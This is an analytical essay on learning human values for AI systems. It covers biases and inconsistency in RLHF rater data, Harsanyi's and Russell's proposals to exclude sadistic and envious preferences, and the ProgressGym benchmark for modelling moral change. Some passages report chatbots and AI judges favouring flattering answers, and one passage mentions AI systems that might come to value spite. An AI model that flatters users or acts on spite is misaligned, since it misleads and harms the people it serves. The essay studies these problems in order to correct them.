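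People's preference for longer answers is much stronger in some datasets than in others. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests automatic judges in several languages, found that people judging the relevance of answers in Hindi preferred the longer one 85.6 percent of the time. Applying the same length correction to every dataset would therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

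There is less evidence on how confidence affects ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data and recommends fact-checking and expert raters. The warning is plausible, but engineers can't tell from it how large a correction to make.

### Tired, hurried and inconsistent raters

Tired raters who pick at random do limited harm because they only pull the result toward an even split. Fatigue causes systematic error when tired raters take the same shortcut. Suppose half of all raters stop reading and pick the longer answer, while the attentive half prefer the shorter, correct one 80 percent of the time. The longer answer then wins 60 percent of comparisons (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2).

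People who label text seem to develop shortcuts over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the emotional tone of texts. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the last batches 1.7 to 1.9 times. For two of the three, the rise was steady, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. But the study covered only three people, and they were not comparing chatbot answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public votes on pairs of answers, warns that some voters may not read both, but it does not measure this.

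Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain could shift raters' judgments in the same direction. Workers who spend weeks reviewing distressing material might, for example, come to prefer warmer answers. Averaging over more workers would not cancel the shift if they all worked under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that there is little public evidence about strain among people who rank chatbot answers.

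Inconsistency is easier to document. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. She probably had no opinion of the greeting and gave a number because the form required one.

In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. The scale may explain some of this link, though. A person who scores nearly everything above 90 has no room to contradict herself by 15 points,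 the study's threshold for inconsistency, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. The reversals still show that choosing whose ratings to keep can change what a chatbot learns to refuse.

### What people say about their choices

Even a careful, consistent rater may not be expressing her values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues introduced Re3Culture, a dataset on the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and published an analysis of PRISM alongside it. For the analysis, they selected conversations that people had started specifically to discuss values or controversial subjects, and used a language model to sort the reasons people gave for their ratings. Each explanation could mention several reasons.

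| Reason | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of answers into four equal groups by how much the values they expressed differed. From the most similar pairs to the most different, the share of explanations mentioning values was 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 percent. After the first increase, the share fell as the difference in values grew. If values decided these choices, people should mention them more when the two answers express very different values.

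The 11.4 percent is probably an underestimate of how much values matter. People don't write down everything that influences them, and someone who praises an answer as helpful may mean that it helped with something she cares about deeply. But a reward model receives only the choice, not the written explanation. If it scores an answer about euthanasia highly, the reason may be the answer's moral position or its clear paragraphs.

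People can also use the same word for different values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 1,500 short descriptions, also from PRISM, of how people wanted an AI to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and a few that it should voice unpopular views. Two raters who both reward "truthful" answers could therefore consistently prefer different ones.

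### Modeling the raters

One way to repair the data is to give each rater her own reliability, replacing the single β in the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate βᵢ for rater i. Suppose the 60 percent vote for the flattering answer about the Great Wall came from 100 raters who judged many similar pairs. Seventy of them chose flattery 75 percent of the time, and 30 chose the correction 75 percent of the time. If no βᵢ can be negative, the best fit gives the 30 a reliability of zero, as if they were guessing, so their votes no longer affect the estimate even though they were usually right. With β = 1 for the other 70, the gap in favor of flattery grows from 0.41 to ln 3, or about 1.10.

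Allowing negative reliabilities does not help. The data then fit equally well whether flattery is better and 30 raters prefer the worse answer, or the correction is better and 70 do. This is the sign-flipped pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The usual way to exclude it is to assume that most raters are right more often than wrong, but that assumption is in doubt when one of the answers is flattering. A company could instead measure reliability on questions with known answers, but it would have to assume that raters who catch arithmetic errors also resist flattery.

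Models of hidden context make a different assumption, that the choice depends on something nobody recorded, such as the rater's background or what she took "helpful" to mean:

P(first answer preferred) = sum over contexts z of P(z) × P(first answer preferred given z)

Such a model could find the groups of 70 and 30 if each person made several choices, and this would describe the raters more accurately than treating them as a single crowd with a mild liking for flattery. One choice per person would not be enough, because 100 people who each choose flattery 60 percent of the time would produce the same total. Even if the model finds the groups, the engineers still have to decide whether the groups differ in taste or one is mistaken. If they assume the difference is taste and give each group what it prefers, 70 people will keep hearing that the wall is visible from the Moon. If every rater has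 the same bias, the model will find only one group and its results will be no different.

### Asking for reasons

People's reasons for preferring a chatbot can show what they valued in it, which the choice alone does not. In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An engineer who wanted to build a good adviser could give such choices less weight.

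Relying on raters' stated reasons also assumes that they know why they chose an answer and say so honestly. A rater who prefers an answer because it compliments them may sincerely write that it was helpful, which is the reason people give most often.

Yao and colleagues tried a more structured version for Re3Culture. Participants ranked the values that bore on a question before writing their own answer to it. A language model judged 95.3 percent of the answers consistent with the participants' ranked values. When the researchers secretly swapped the top two values, it still judged 84.5 percent consistent. The order of the values carries some information, but most answers fit either order. The method is better at separating people who agree for different reasons. A participant from Singapore wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation for the sake of accuracy, while one from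 China wanted the same to protect public order. They might well disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

### Written principles in place of ratings

Companies can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model compares answers using a short list of written principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ones. A company can write a principle that names an error raters keep making. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accurate chatbot's written instruction raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, although the researchers gave it to the model during use and did not train the model on it.

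This approach assumes that the principles are good and that the model applies them as intended. Replacing human raters with a model does not by itself remove the errors, because automatic judges have their own biases, some worse than people's. On the matched pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human raters called a comparison a tie and the automatic judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7 percent of cases. These judges were not applying a constitution, and a principle against flattery might have changed the result.

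Principles also leave a lot open. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle of being helpful is compatible with supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the ideas. Adding a principle may settle this case but cause unexpected trouble in another.

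Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower rule that keeps the ratings. Engineers subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. In the Great Wall example the penalty is 0.41, and the chatbot still flatters 30 percent of the time, as it did before training. They prove that this is the smallest change to the training outcome that prevents an increase. In practice, a program has to recognize both the false belief and the agreement, and someone has to decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for the Great Wall but much harder for the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

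As a related fix, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with human judges fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Some critics think better ratings would still measure the wrong thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79 percent never defined values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, cite these figures and argue that preferences are evidence about values but not interchangeable with them. In their example, a professor has always refused thesis extensions because she values consistency. Her digital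 assistant therefore refuses one to a student with a family emergency, though she would have put care for the student first in that case.

The review gives a limited picture of the field. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, three of them about training language models as assistants, and sampled later papers that cited them, so they were likely to find many that relied on preferences. The people who classified the papers agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 75 percent of the time on whether it defined values. The 82 percent figure is therefore the more reliable of the two, at least for this line of research.

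Edelman and colleagues think that if someone puts her career before her relationships, a ranking of her options is the same whether she is ambitious or gives in to pressure from her family. They think it also leaves out reasons, such as that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. Economists can exclude choices made under bad conditions, as Bernheim and Rangel do, but they need a standard from outside to decide which conditions are bad.

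Their alternative, proposed in December 2025, is to build "thick models of value". These restrict what can count as a value without listing the correct ones, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. One version defines a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice, and not merely as a means to something else. An earlier project used this definition to interview people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, which could be whether the reply was kind or supportive. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can share such a value, whereas they would split over what to recommend if asked for a ranking and might offer slogans if asked for principles.

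This helps in deciding how a chatbot should speak. It helps less when the chatbot has to recommend something, because two people who both attend to kindness may still disagree about what is kind. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

A defender of ratings can answer that researchers can at least measure a preference. They can ask again, compare the answer with later choices and discover that they were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues found the inconsistencies in PRISM this way, and they want to improve the measurement, not abandon ratings. A rating also leaves the judgment to the rater. Under a thick model, whoever writes the definition decides whether a wish for wealth or fame is a value or only a means. Edelman and colleagues recognize this danger and say their models should not impose any one picture of a good life. But a definition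 that excluded nothing would be no better than a ranking at distinguishing a value from an addiction.

The argument from people's own judgment is stronger in principle than in current practice. The person who rates an answer is often not the one who will live with its consequences, and 91 percent of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed did not specify whose values they meant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, which people with different values could accept. For example, we expect a doctor to tell us the truth about a test result even if we would rate a comforting lie more highly. Most patients would probably endorse that standard if asked, and in that sense it also rests on their preferences, though not the ones they would express by comparing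 two answers.

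## A person who wants others to suffer: excluding cruel preferences

Suppose a man enjoys seeing other people in pain. He knows what they feel, chooses calmly, and wants the same thing year after year. When he has time to reflect, he says so openly. As with the commuter who enjoyed humiliating her classmate, an observer looking for temptation, ignorance or pressure would find nothing to correct. Behavior alone could not show whether the prison guard was cruel or had lost his temper, but assume other evidence has settled the question for this man.

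A machine that served only a person who wants others to suffer would be dangerous. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a household robot whose owner, Harriet, is a sadist. The robot would look for ways to hurt people and then tell her about the harm so that she could enjoy it. Making Harriet legally liable would not help much, because the robot could stay within the law or avoid detection.

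### Whether cruelty would survive reflection

Some people doubt that anyone would remain cruel after enough thought. The online post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* discusses "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what a person would want if he knew more and thought longer. Its best guess is that the vast majority of people, including so-called bad actors, would want a world full of flourishing beings. It adds that dictators have friends too, and probably spend most of their days on ordinary concerns. Althaus is more worried. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that traits such as sadism and psychopathy may corrupt some people, so solving AI alignment would not guarantee a good future.

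Nobody can test this on a fully informed and perfectly calm person, but there is evidence that people can be spiteful under ordinary conditions. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which people are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves, and distinguishes this from punishing someone who has broken a social norm. Buhler (2025) argues in *Understanding Sadism* that some people's preferences seem at least partly sadistic, meaning that these people genuinely prefer more suffering, at least under some conditions.

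People who want others to suffer might change their minds on reflection, but their wish doesn't have to depend on a false belief or a mistake in logic. One could define reflection so that it always makes people kind, as someone who believes that the true self is morally good might, but this would be a moral judgment presented as the correction of an error.

### Harsanyi's two steps

John Harsanyi addressed the problem in his 1977 essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. As a utilitarian, he wanted moral rules that maximize social utility, which he built up from individual utilities. He measured each person's utility by their own preferences, because he held that nothing else can determine what is good or bad for someone. He called this principle preference autonomy.

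His first step replaces manifest preferences with true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person shows in his behavior, including any that depend on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he were fully informed, careful and calm. This step excludes the preferences behind some cruel acts. In one of Russell's examples, an angry and frustrated Harriet slaps a ten-year-old and may regret it immediately. The slap shows a manifest preference that her true preferences do not support.

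The sadist passes this test. Harsanyi's essay *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, from about 1992, makes this clearer, though it discusses drug addiction, not cruelty. Harsanyi now calls true preferences "informed" preferences. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off continuing to take the drug, Harsanyi accepts this as his informed preference. He sets aside compulsions and self-deception as "spurious" preferences, but a man who calmly endorses his own cruelty is neither acting under a compulsion nor deceiving himself.

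The second step is therefore to exclude some true preferences from social utility. Harsanyi names those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice". The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his wishes for food, medical care and friendship still count in full, but the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing".

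The words about motive are essential to this argument. Russell quotes the sentence without them, which leaves a principle that no amount of goodwill can oblige anyone to help one person hurt another, even when the first is a victim fighting off an attacker. Harsanyi's version depends on why someone wants to do harm, so anyone applying it has to know the reason.

Harsanyi also conceded that his rule lacked a general theory. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had argued that people must respect only one another's legitimate interests, and excluding cruelty would be a special case of that principle. But Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance, but left it for another occasion. His four examples are easy to recognize in extreme cases, but they don't provide a way to classify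 new ones.

### A victim and a crowd

A simple calculation shows why a utilitarian might want the second step. Suppose k spectators each have a well-being of 4, and a victim has a well-being of 6 if they spare him and 0 if they have him hurt. Each spectator also values the victim's well-being at −0.5 per unit, so

utility of a spectator = 4 − 0.5 × well-being of the victim

With k spectators, sparing the victim gives each spectator a utility of 1 and the victim 6, for a total of k + 6. Hurting him gives each spectator 4 and the victim 0, for a total of 4k. The totals are equal with two spectators, and with three or more, hurting him gives the higher total. If we set the weight of −0.5 to zero, sparing him is better by 6 for any number of spectators.

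| Spectators | Spare him, cruelty counted | Hurt him, cruelty counted | Spare him, cruelty excluded | Hurt him, cruelty excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 100 | 106 | 400 | 406 | 400 |

The exclusion works only if the spectators' pleasure is not counted as part of their own well-being. Suppose that watching raises each spectator's own well-being from 4 to 5. With the weight of −0.5 set to zero, hurting the victim now gives 5k and sparing him gives 4k + 6, so hurting him again produces the higher total when there are seven or more spectators. A designer who wants the victim to be safe from a crowd of any size must therefore exclude both the spectators' preference for his suffering and the pleasure they get from it. Russell acknowledges considerable dispute about whether a person's own well-being can be neatly separated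 from his preferences about others.

Harsanyi's utilitarianism offers another possible defense. He judged general rules instead of single acts, considering how people would behave and feel if everyone knew the rules. A rule that let crowds hurt people would frighten anyone who might be the next victim. Each spectator gains 3 from the cruelty, so if fear of the rule took more than 3 from each of them, the total would favor sparing the victim at any crowd size. But this protects a victim only if the spectators think they could end up in his place. If they know they never will, the original calculation still applies.

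The exclusion can also be expressed as a change in how much each person counts. In 1955, Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions, an agent acting for a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The agent and the members must all follow the standard axioms of rational choice, and the agent must be indifferent between two outcomes whenever all the members are. As Russell notes, the proof also needs everyone to have the same factual beliefs. Tan and colleagues report that AI researchers who want machines to add up human preferences often rely on this theorem. It does not fix the weights. For the spectators and their victim,

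total well-being = sum of the spectators' utilities + (1 + k/2) × utility of the victim

Ignoring the cruelty of three spectators thus has the same effect as counting the victim's utility 2.5 times, or 51 times if there are 100 spectators. Harsanyi would deny that this favors the victim, since he removes the cruelty before adding up the utilities and then gives everyone equal weight. But the theorem is equally compatible with a sum that includes the cruelty, so it doesn't determine whether we should remove it.

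### Smart's contrary view

Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed with him. Smart thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. In his best-known example, the only conscious being in the universe falsely believes that others are being tortured and is delighted. Smart considered this universe better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. The sadist is happy, and there is nobody for him to harm. Smart thought our disgust is understandable because sadists in the real world usually do harm people.

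It is hard to say what is wrong with the deluded sadist's pleasure without appealing to something other than welfare, but the example works because there is no real victim. Harsanyi could let the man enjoy his fantasy, just as he could let a sadist watch horror films, and still refuse to count a wish that a real person should suffer. Smart's view protects a real victim from a crowd of sadists only if the victim's suffering and any later harm from the cruelty outweigh the crowd's pleasure. A utilitarian can consistently accept the result for 100 spectators, but most people would probably take it as a reason to doubt the method of adding up welfare.

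### Counting each person once

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in the 1970s, between personal preferences, about a person's own life, and external ones, about what other people should have or do. He thought a utilitarian who counts external preferences fails to treat people as equals, because some then gain or lose according to how others feel about them. Sen and Williams give an example that involves no sadism. Mr. A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms. B not read it. Many people would give his stronger wish less moral weight because what Ms. B reads is her own business.

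Dworkin's distinction would also exclude kindness. The reason becomes clearer in Russell's model of two people, Alice and Bob, which uses a "caring factor" C for how much one values the other's well-being:

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + C × Bob's well-being

Bob's utility has the same form, with his own caring factor. Suppose Alice is selfish, with a factor of 0, and Bob values her well-being at 0.5 per unit. Adding their utilities gives

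1.5 × Alice's well-being + 1 × Bob's well-being

A machine that maximizes this sum will tend to give more to Alice, because Bob is nice and she isn't. Russell accepts this because Bob would be content, and he asks skeptics to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. The outcome is harder to accept if she is a selfish colleague. Removing every external preference gives each person a weight of 1, so the crowd can't outvote its victim and Alice can't benefit from Bob's good nature.

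Harsanyi eventually adopted this broader rule, saying in a note to his later essay that social utility should leave out all external preferences. These preferences may still affect how well an individual's own life is going, so a mother's utility can depend on her child's health. The rule gives him the criterion he lacked in 1977, because an observer no longer has to decide which preferences are hostile. But it also discards much harmless concern for others, such as a wish that strangers in a distant country have clean water. The strangers' own wish for clean water still counts, but future generations and animals may be represented only by the preferences of people who care about them, which the rule excludes.

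### Russell's proposal for machines

Russell wants machines to learn preferences from behavior without copying the behavior. One of his examples is an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university education. A machine that watched him would learn how much he wants them to be educated, and would look for ways to help him that hurt nobody. Russell adds that people who actively prefer others' suffering may need different treatment, because the suffering is itself their goal.

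Russell calls the spectators' preferences negative altruism, which in his model means a caring factor below zero (−0.5 for the spectators). Citing Harsanyi, he thinks it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" by ignoring such preferences. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides for a talk, he is less cautious and tells designers to "zero out" negative altruism, giving sadism, pride and envy as examples. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a paper he wrote after the book, still lists relative preferences, such as the wish to be ahead of others, among the open problems.

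Russell describes a different kind of limit in a reply that the magazine editor Nathan Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*. He says that a person's right to life should override another person's religious belief that requires killing him, "every time", and that this puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. A bound on each person's weight would not be enough. If we limited the spectators' weight to −0.1 per unit, sparing the victim would give a total of 3.4k + 6 and hurting him 4k, so hurting him would still have the higher total with 11 or more spectators. To protect him every time, a designer must either set the weight to zero or give the victim a right that no total can override.

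### The same blow for different reasons

Harsanyi's rule and Russell's both require a machine to know why someone wants to hurt another person. Suppose a shopkeeper hits a boy in his shop. He may enjoy hurting children, or he may be afraid that the boy has a knife. He may think the boy deserves it for stealing last week, or want to discourage him from stealing again. Both rules discard the enjoyment and keep the wish for safety, but a video of the blow could look the same in all four cases.

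Punishment is the hardest of these to classify. Russell treats revenge as a form of malice but acknowledges that it helps keep a community's members in line. He suggests replacing it with an equally effective policy of deterrence and prevention, which would weigh the harm to the offender against the benefit to society. This would preserve the useful effects of punishment without counting anyone's wish to see the offender suffer. But someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer will object that Russell has classified a view about justice as malice. The economic games avoid this problem by removing the provocation, which is seldom possible outside the laboratory. If a player pays to reduce the earnings of a stranger who has done nothing to him, he cannot be punishing the stranger.

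Context can still reveal a lot about a person's motives. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes a person taking money from a cash machine. She may be withdrawing it, stealing it with a secret code or acting in a film, and an observer who notices a camera crew will know she is acting. Russell also thinks machines could learn about motives from novels, some of which directly explain why characters act as they do. Novels would give a machine a reasonable starting point, but novelists and their readers share the same assumptions about human nature, some of which may be false.

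A machine could also offer the shopkeeper another way to get what he wants. If he hits people because he is afraid of thieves, he should welcome a lock, a camera or a guard. If he still looks for boys to hit once the shop is secure, fear is no longer a good explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to his reaction to the lock as well, so the test needs the modest assumption that he usually acts in line with his own values. The test also has a practical advantage, because giving a sadist a lock he doesn't need does less harm than ignoring a frightened man's wish and leaving him in danger.

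### Envy and fairness

Harsanyi lists envy beside sadism, and Russell shows that in a simple model the two have the same effect. Let E measure how much Alice minds Bob being better off than she is, and P how much she enjoys being better off than he is. Then

Alice's utility = own well-being + C × Bob's − E × (Bob's − own) + P × (own − Bob's)

= (1 + E + P) × own well-being + (C − E − P) × Bob's well-being

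If E is 1 and the other two are 0, her utility is twice her own well-being minus Bob's. Dividing by 2 doesn't change her choices, and it gives her own well-being minus half of Bob's. She will therefore act exactly like one of the spectators, even though she doesn't value suffering for its own sake.

The same formula makes envy hard to remove. Suppose Alice cares about Bob at 0.8 and envies him at 0.5. Her utility is then 1.5 times her own well-being plus 0.3 times his, so she makes the same choices as someone with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy. If the designer sets envy to zero, concern for Bob should count at 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for the other person, but the machine cannot distinguish them by their behavior. Russell recognizes this difficulty.

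In practice, envy should be easier to tell from sadism than the formula suggests, because most envious people presumably stop minding once the other person is no longer ahead. A sadist would go on hurting someone who was already worse off. Someone concerned with fairness would also want the gap closed when she was ahead, even if she would lose something by it. An observer who saw the same person behind, level with and ahead of others could learn a lot about her motives, but most people spend much of their lives in only one of these positions.

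Suppose a worker learns that a colleague earns twice as much for the same job, and says that if the company won't raise her pay, it should cut his. She would gain nothing from the cut, so a filter for envy might discard her wish, even though she may see it as a demand for equal treatment. If a machine regularly made this mistake while advising a company or a government, it would dismiss complaints from people at the bottom more often than from people at the top, who have less to envy.

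Russell illustrates envy with a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children. Few people would want a machine to give weight to that preference. But envy and pride are so common, and so closely tied to ordinary ambition, that Russell warns against ignoring them without careful thought. He suggests that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. This is a good reason to treat sadism and envy separately, which neither Harsanyi's 1977 list nor Russell's slides do.

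### Who decides what to exclude

Russell says that AI researchers have no business deciding what people's preferences should be, and that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants to avoid, but excluding cruelty does put in a value. Sen and Williams similarly ask how far utilitarians can adjust the meaning of "utility" to escape unwelcome results before they hold a different theory. Harsanyi's later essay allows a person's preferences to be judged only by his own informed preferences and by the interests of others that morality protects. This doesn't settle the matter, because Harsanyi defines morality by the rules that maximize social utility, and he can't calculate social utility until he has decided which preferences to exclude.

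A defender of the exclusion can reply that the designer has no neutral option. Counting the spectators' cruelty at full weight is also a moral judgment, with worse consequences for the victim. Refusing to count a wish for someone's suffering is also a much smaller imposition than telling people how to live. People who disagree about religion, work and raising children can still agree that nobody's pain should count as a benefit to a stranger who enjoys it. The reply is persuasive for sadism, but it weakens as the filter widens to revenge, envy and disapproval of how other people live, because there the designer has to take sides in real disputes.

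The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggests how people could do some of the filtering themselves. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), he distinguishes filters on what goes into a social decision from filters on what comes out. Rights filter the output, as in Russell's remark about the right to life, while Harsanyi and Dworkin filter the input. Goodin argues that people often filter their own preferences when they have to defend a proposal in public, because they need reasons that others could accept. A machine could ask people which of their wishes they would defend to everyone affected. Many would drop a petty or spiteful wish without anyone overruling them. The calm sadist might not, or he might say that he only wanted to deter crime, and the machine would again have to work out his motive.

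Developers can also filter for spite before deploying a system. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* considers how an AI system might come to value harming others, for example by inferring spite, correctly or incorrectly, from human preferences. The suggested precautions include filtering out human feedback that could reward spite and not selecting systems for how far they outperform rivals. The post raises the possibility that a system without spite would be easier for others to exploit, but it does not currently treat this as a reason to leave the spite in.

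## Societies that accepted slavery: learning from a historical record

A slaveholder in Charleston in 1820 wanted what his neighbors wanted, unlike the sadist, whose neighbors would object. Courts enforced the slaveholder's claim to own people, and ministers defended it from the pulpit. A machine that learned values from that society's record would find support for slavery both in what people did and in what they said was right.

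A noisy-rationality model assigns a higher value to the more common choice. Suppose 98 of 100 owners keep the people they hold and two set them free. The formula assigns keeping them a value that is higher by (ln 49)/β, about 3.9/β, and treats the two emancipations as errors. Looking for known biases would not help much. Evans and colleagues could suspect temptation because their diner took a detour around the doughnut shop, but an owner who holds people for decades and leaves them to his children shows no such sign of conflict. A filter for malice would not catch him either, since he may want only cheap labor.

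Majority opinion is no better a guide, because it depends on who is counted. In Jamaica before abolition, enslaved people outnumbered free people several times over, so a vote of everyone on the island would probably have ended slavery, while the legal voters would have kept it. In the slave states of the American South, though, enslaved people were only about a third of the population, so slavery's supporters might have won even if everyone had voted.

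### Who is missing from the record

Enslaved people had few choices for an observer to learn from. Suppose 99 of 100 people on a plantation are still there after a year. Anyone who left risked capture, a whipping and sale away from her family. An observer who ignores these risks and treats staying or leaving as a free choice will infer that people value staying more, by (ln 99)/β, or about 4.6/β. Once the observer accounts for the risks, he can conclude only that few people took them, and he learns almost nothing about how much people wanted to be free.

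Some people at the time explained away even enslaved people's decisions to escape. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright described running away as a symptom of a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. He treated the clearest evidence that enslaved people wanted freedom as evidence of a disorder, attributing their escapes to a fault in the planner (how they made decisions) and ignoring the reward function (what they wanted).

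Enslaved people also left fewer texts, partly because several southern states made it a crime to teach them to read. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that surviving writing over-represents literate and well-connected people. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) relays a warning that uneven archives and digitization can lead language models to reproduce colonial hierarchies. A developer could give extra weight to the memoirs of Frederick Douglass and Harriet Jacobs, who both escaped from slavery, but this would not supply the accounts that millions of others never had the chance to write.

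### ProgressGym: learning from nine centuries of change

One response is to learn from how values change instead of from any single period. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that chatbots trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes. They want machines to learn how moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, happens.

Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English and about two thirds of it legal documents. They then further trained separate copies of Meta's language model Llama 3 on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, using the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The resulting 18 models, two for each century, stand in for the people of their time.

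To compare the models' values, Qiu and colleagues use 5,104 questions, such as whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. The answers give each model a score on each of 19 aspects of morality and worldview. The researchers measure the similarity between two models as the cosine of the angle between the models' lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions.

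An AI system then faces three tasks:

- **Following.** The AI learns each century's preferences in turn and scores by its similarity to that century's model. The maximum is 8.
- **Predicting.** The AI gets the same information but earns more for resembling later centuries. The maximum is 45.
- **Co-evolving.** The simulated people also learn from the AI. At each step, the program trains them on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers. It scores the people, not the AI, by the formula used for predicting.

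For each century, that formula takes the highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. If the similarities from earliest to latest are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. In reverse order, the same numbers give 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The formula therefore counts similarity to later centuries as progress, whatever people believed then.

### Keeping up and projecting forward

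For each question, the algorithms compare two answers and record the century's preference as +1 or −1. The lifelong algorithm retrains the AI on the current century's preferences at every step, starting from either the previous step's AI (the iterative version) or the original AI (the independent version).

The extrapolative algorithm projects each preference forward and trains the AI on the projection. Strong projected preferences count more, up to five times as much as an ordinary one. According to a theorem in the paper, the first-order version draws a straight line through the last two centuries and looks one century ahead. The second-order version fits a parabola to the last three and looks two centuries ahead:

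first order = 2 × current − previous

second order = 6 × current − 8 × previous + 3 × the century before that

Suppose the question is whether one person may own another, with +1 for "no" and −1 for "yes", and suppose the preference was −1 until it changed to +1 in the 19th century.

| Current century | Preference | First-order projection | Second-order projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | −1 | −1 | −1 |
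| 19th | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| 20th | +1 | +1 | −5 |
| 21st | +1 | +1 | +1 |

On this question, neither version predicts abolition. In the 18th century, the data available to both are all −1, because they record which answer won and not by how much. In the 20th century, the parabola bends back down and predicts a strong return to slavery. Another definition in the paper lowers the degree of each curve by one, which avoids that prediction but still fails to predict abolition.

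Qiu and colleagues trained the AI with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the better of the iterative and independent results, except for co-evolving, where they report only the iterative one.

| Algorithm | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Predicting, DPO | Co-evolving, RLHF | Co-evolving, DPO |
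|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | failed | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | failed | 38.96 |

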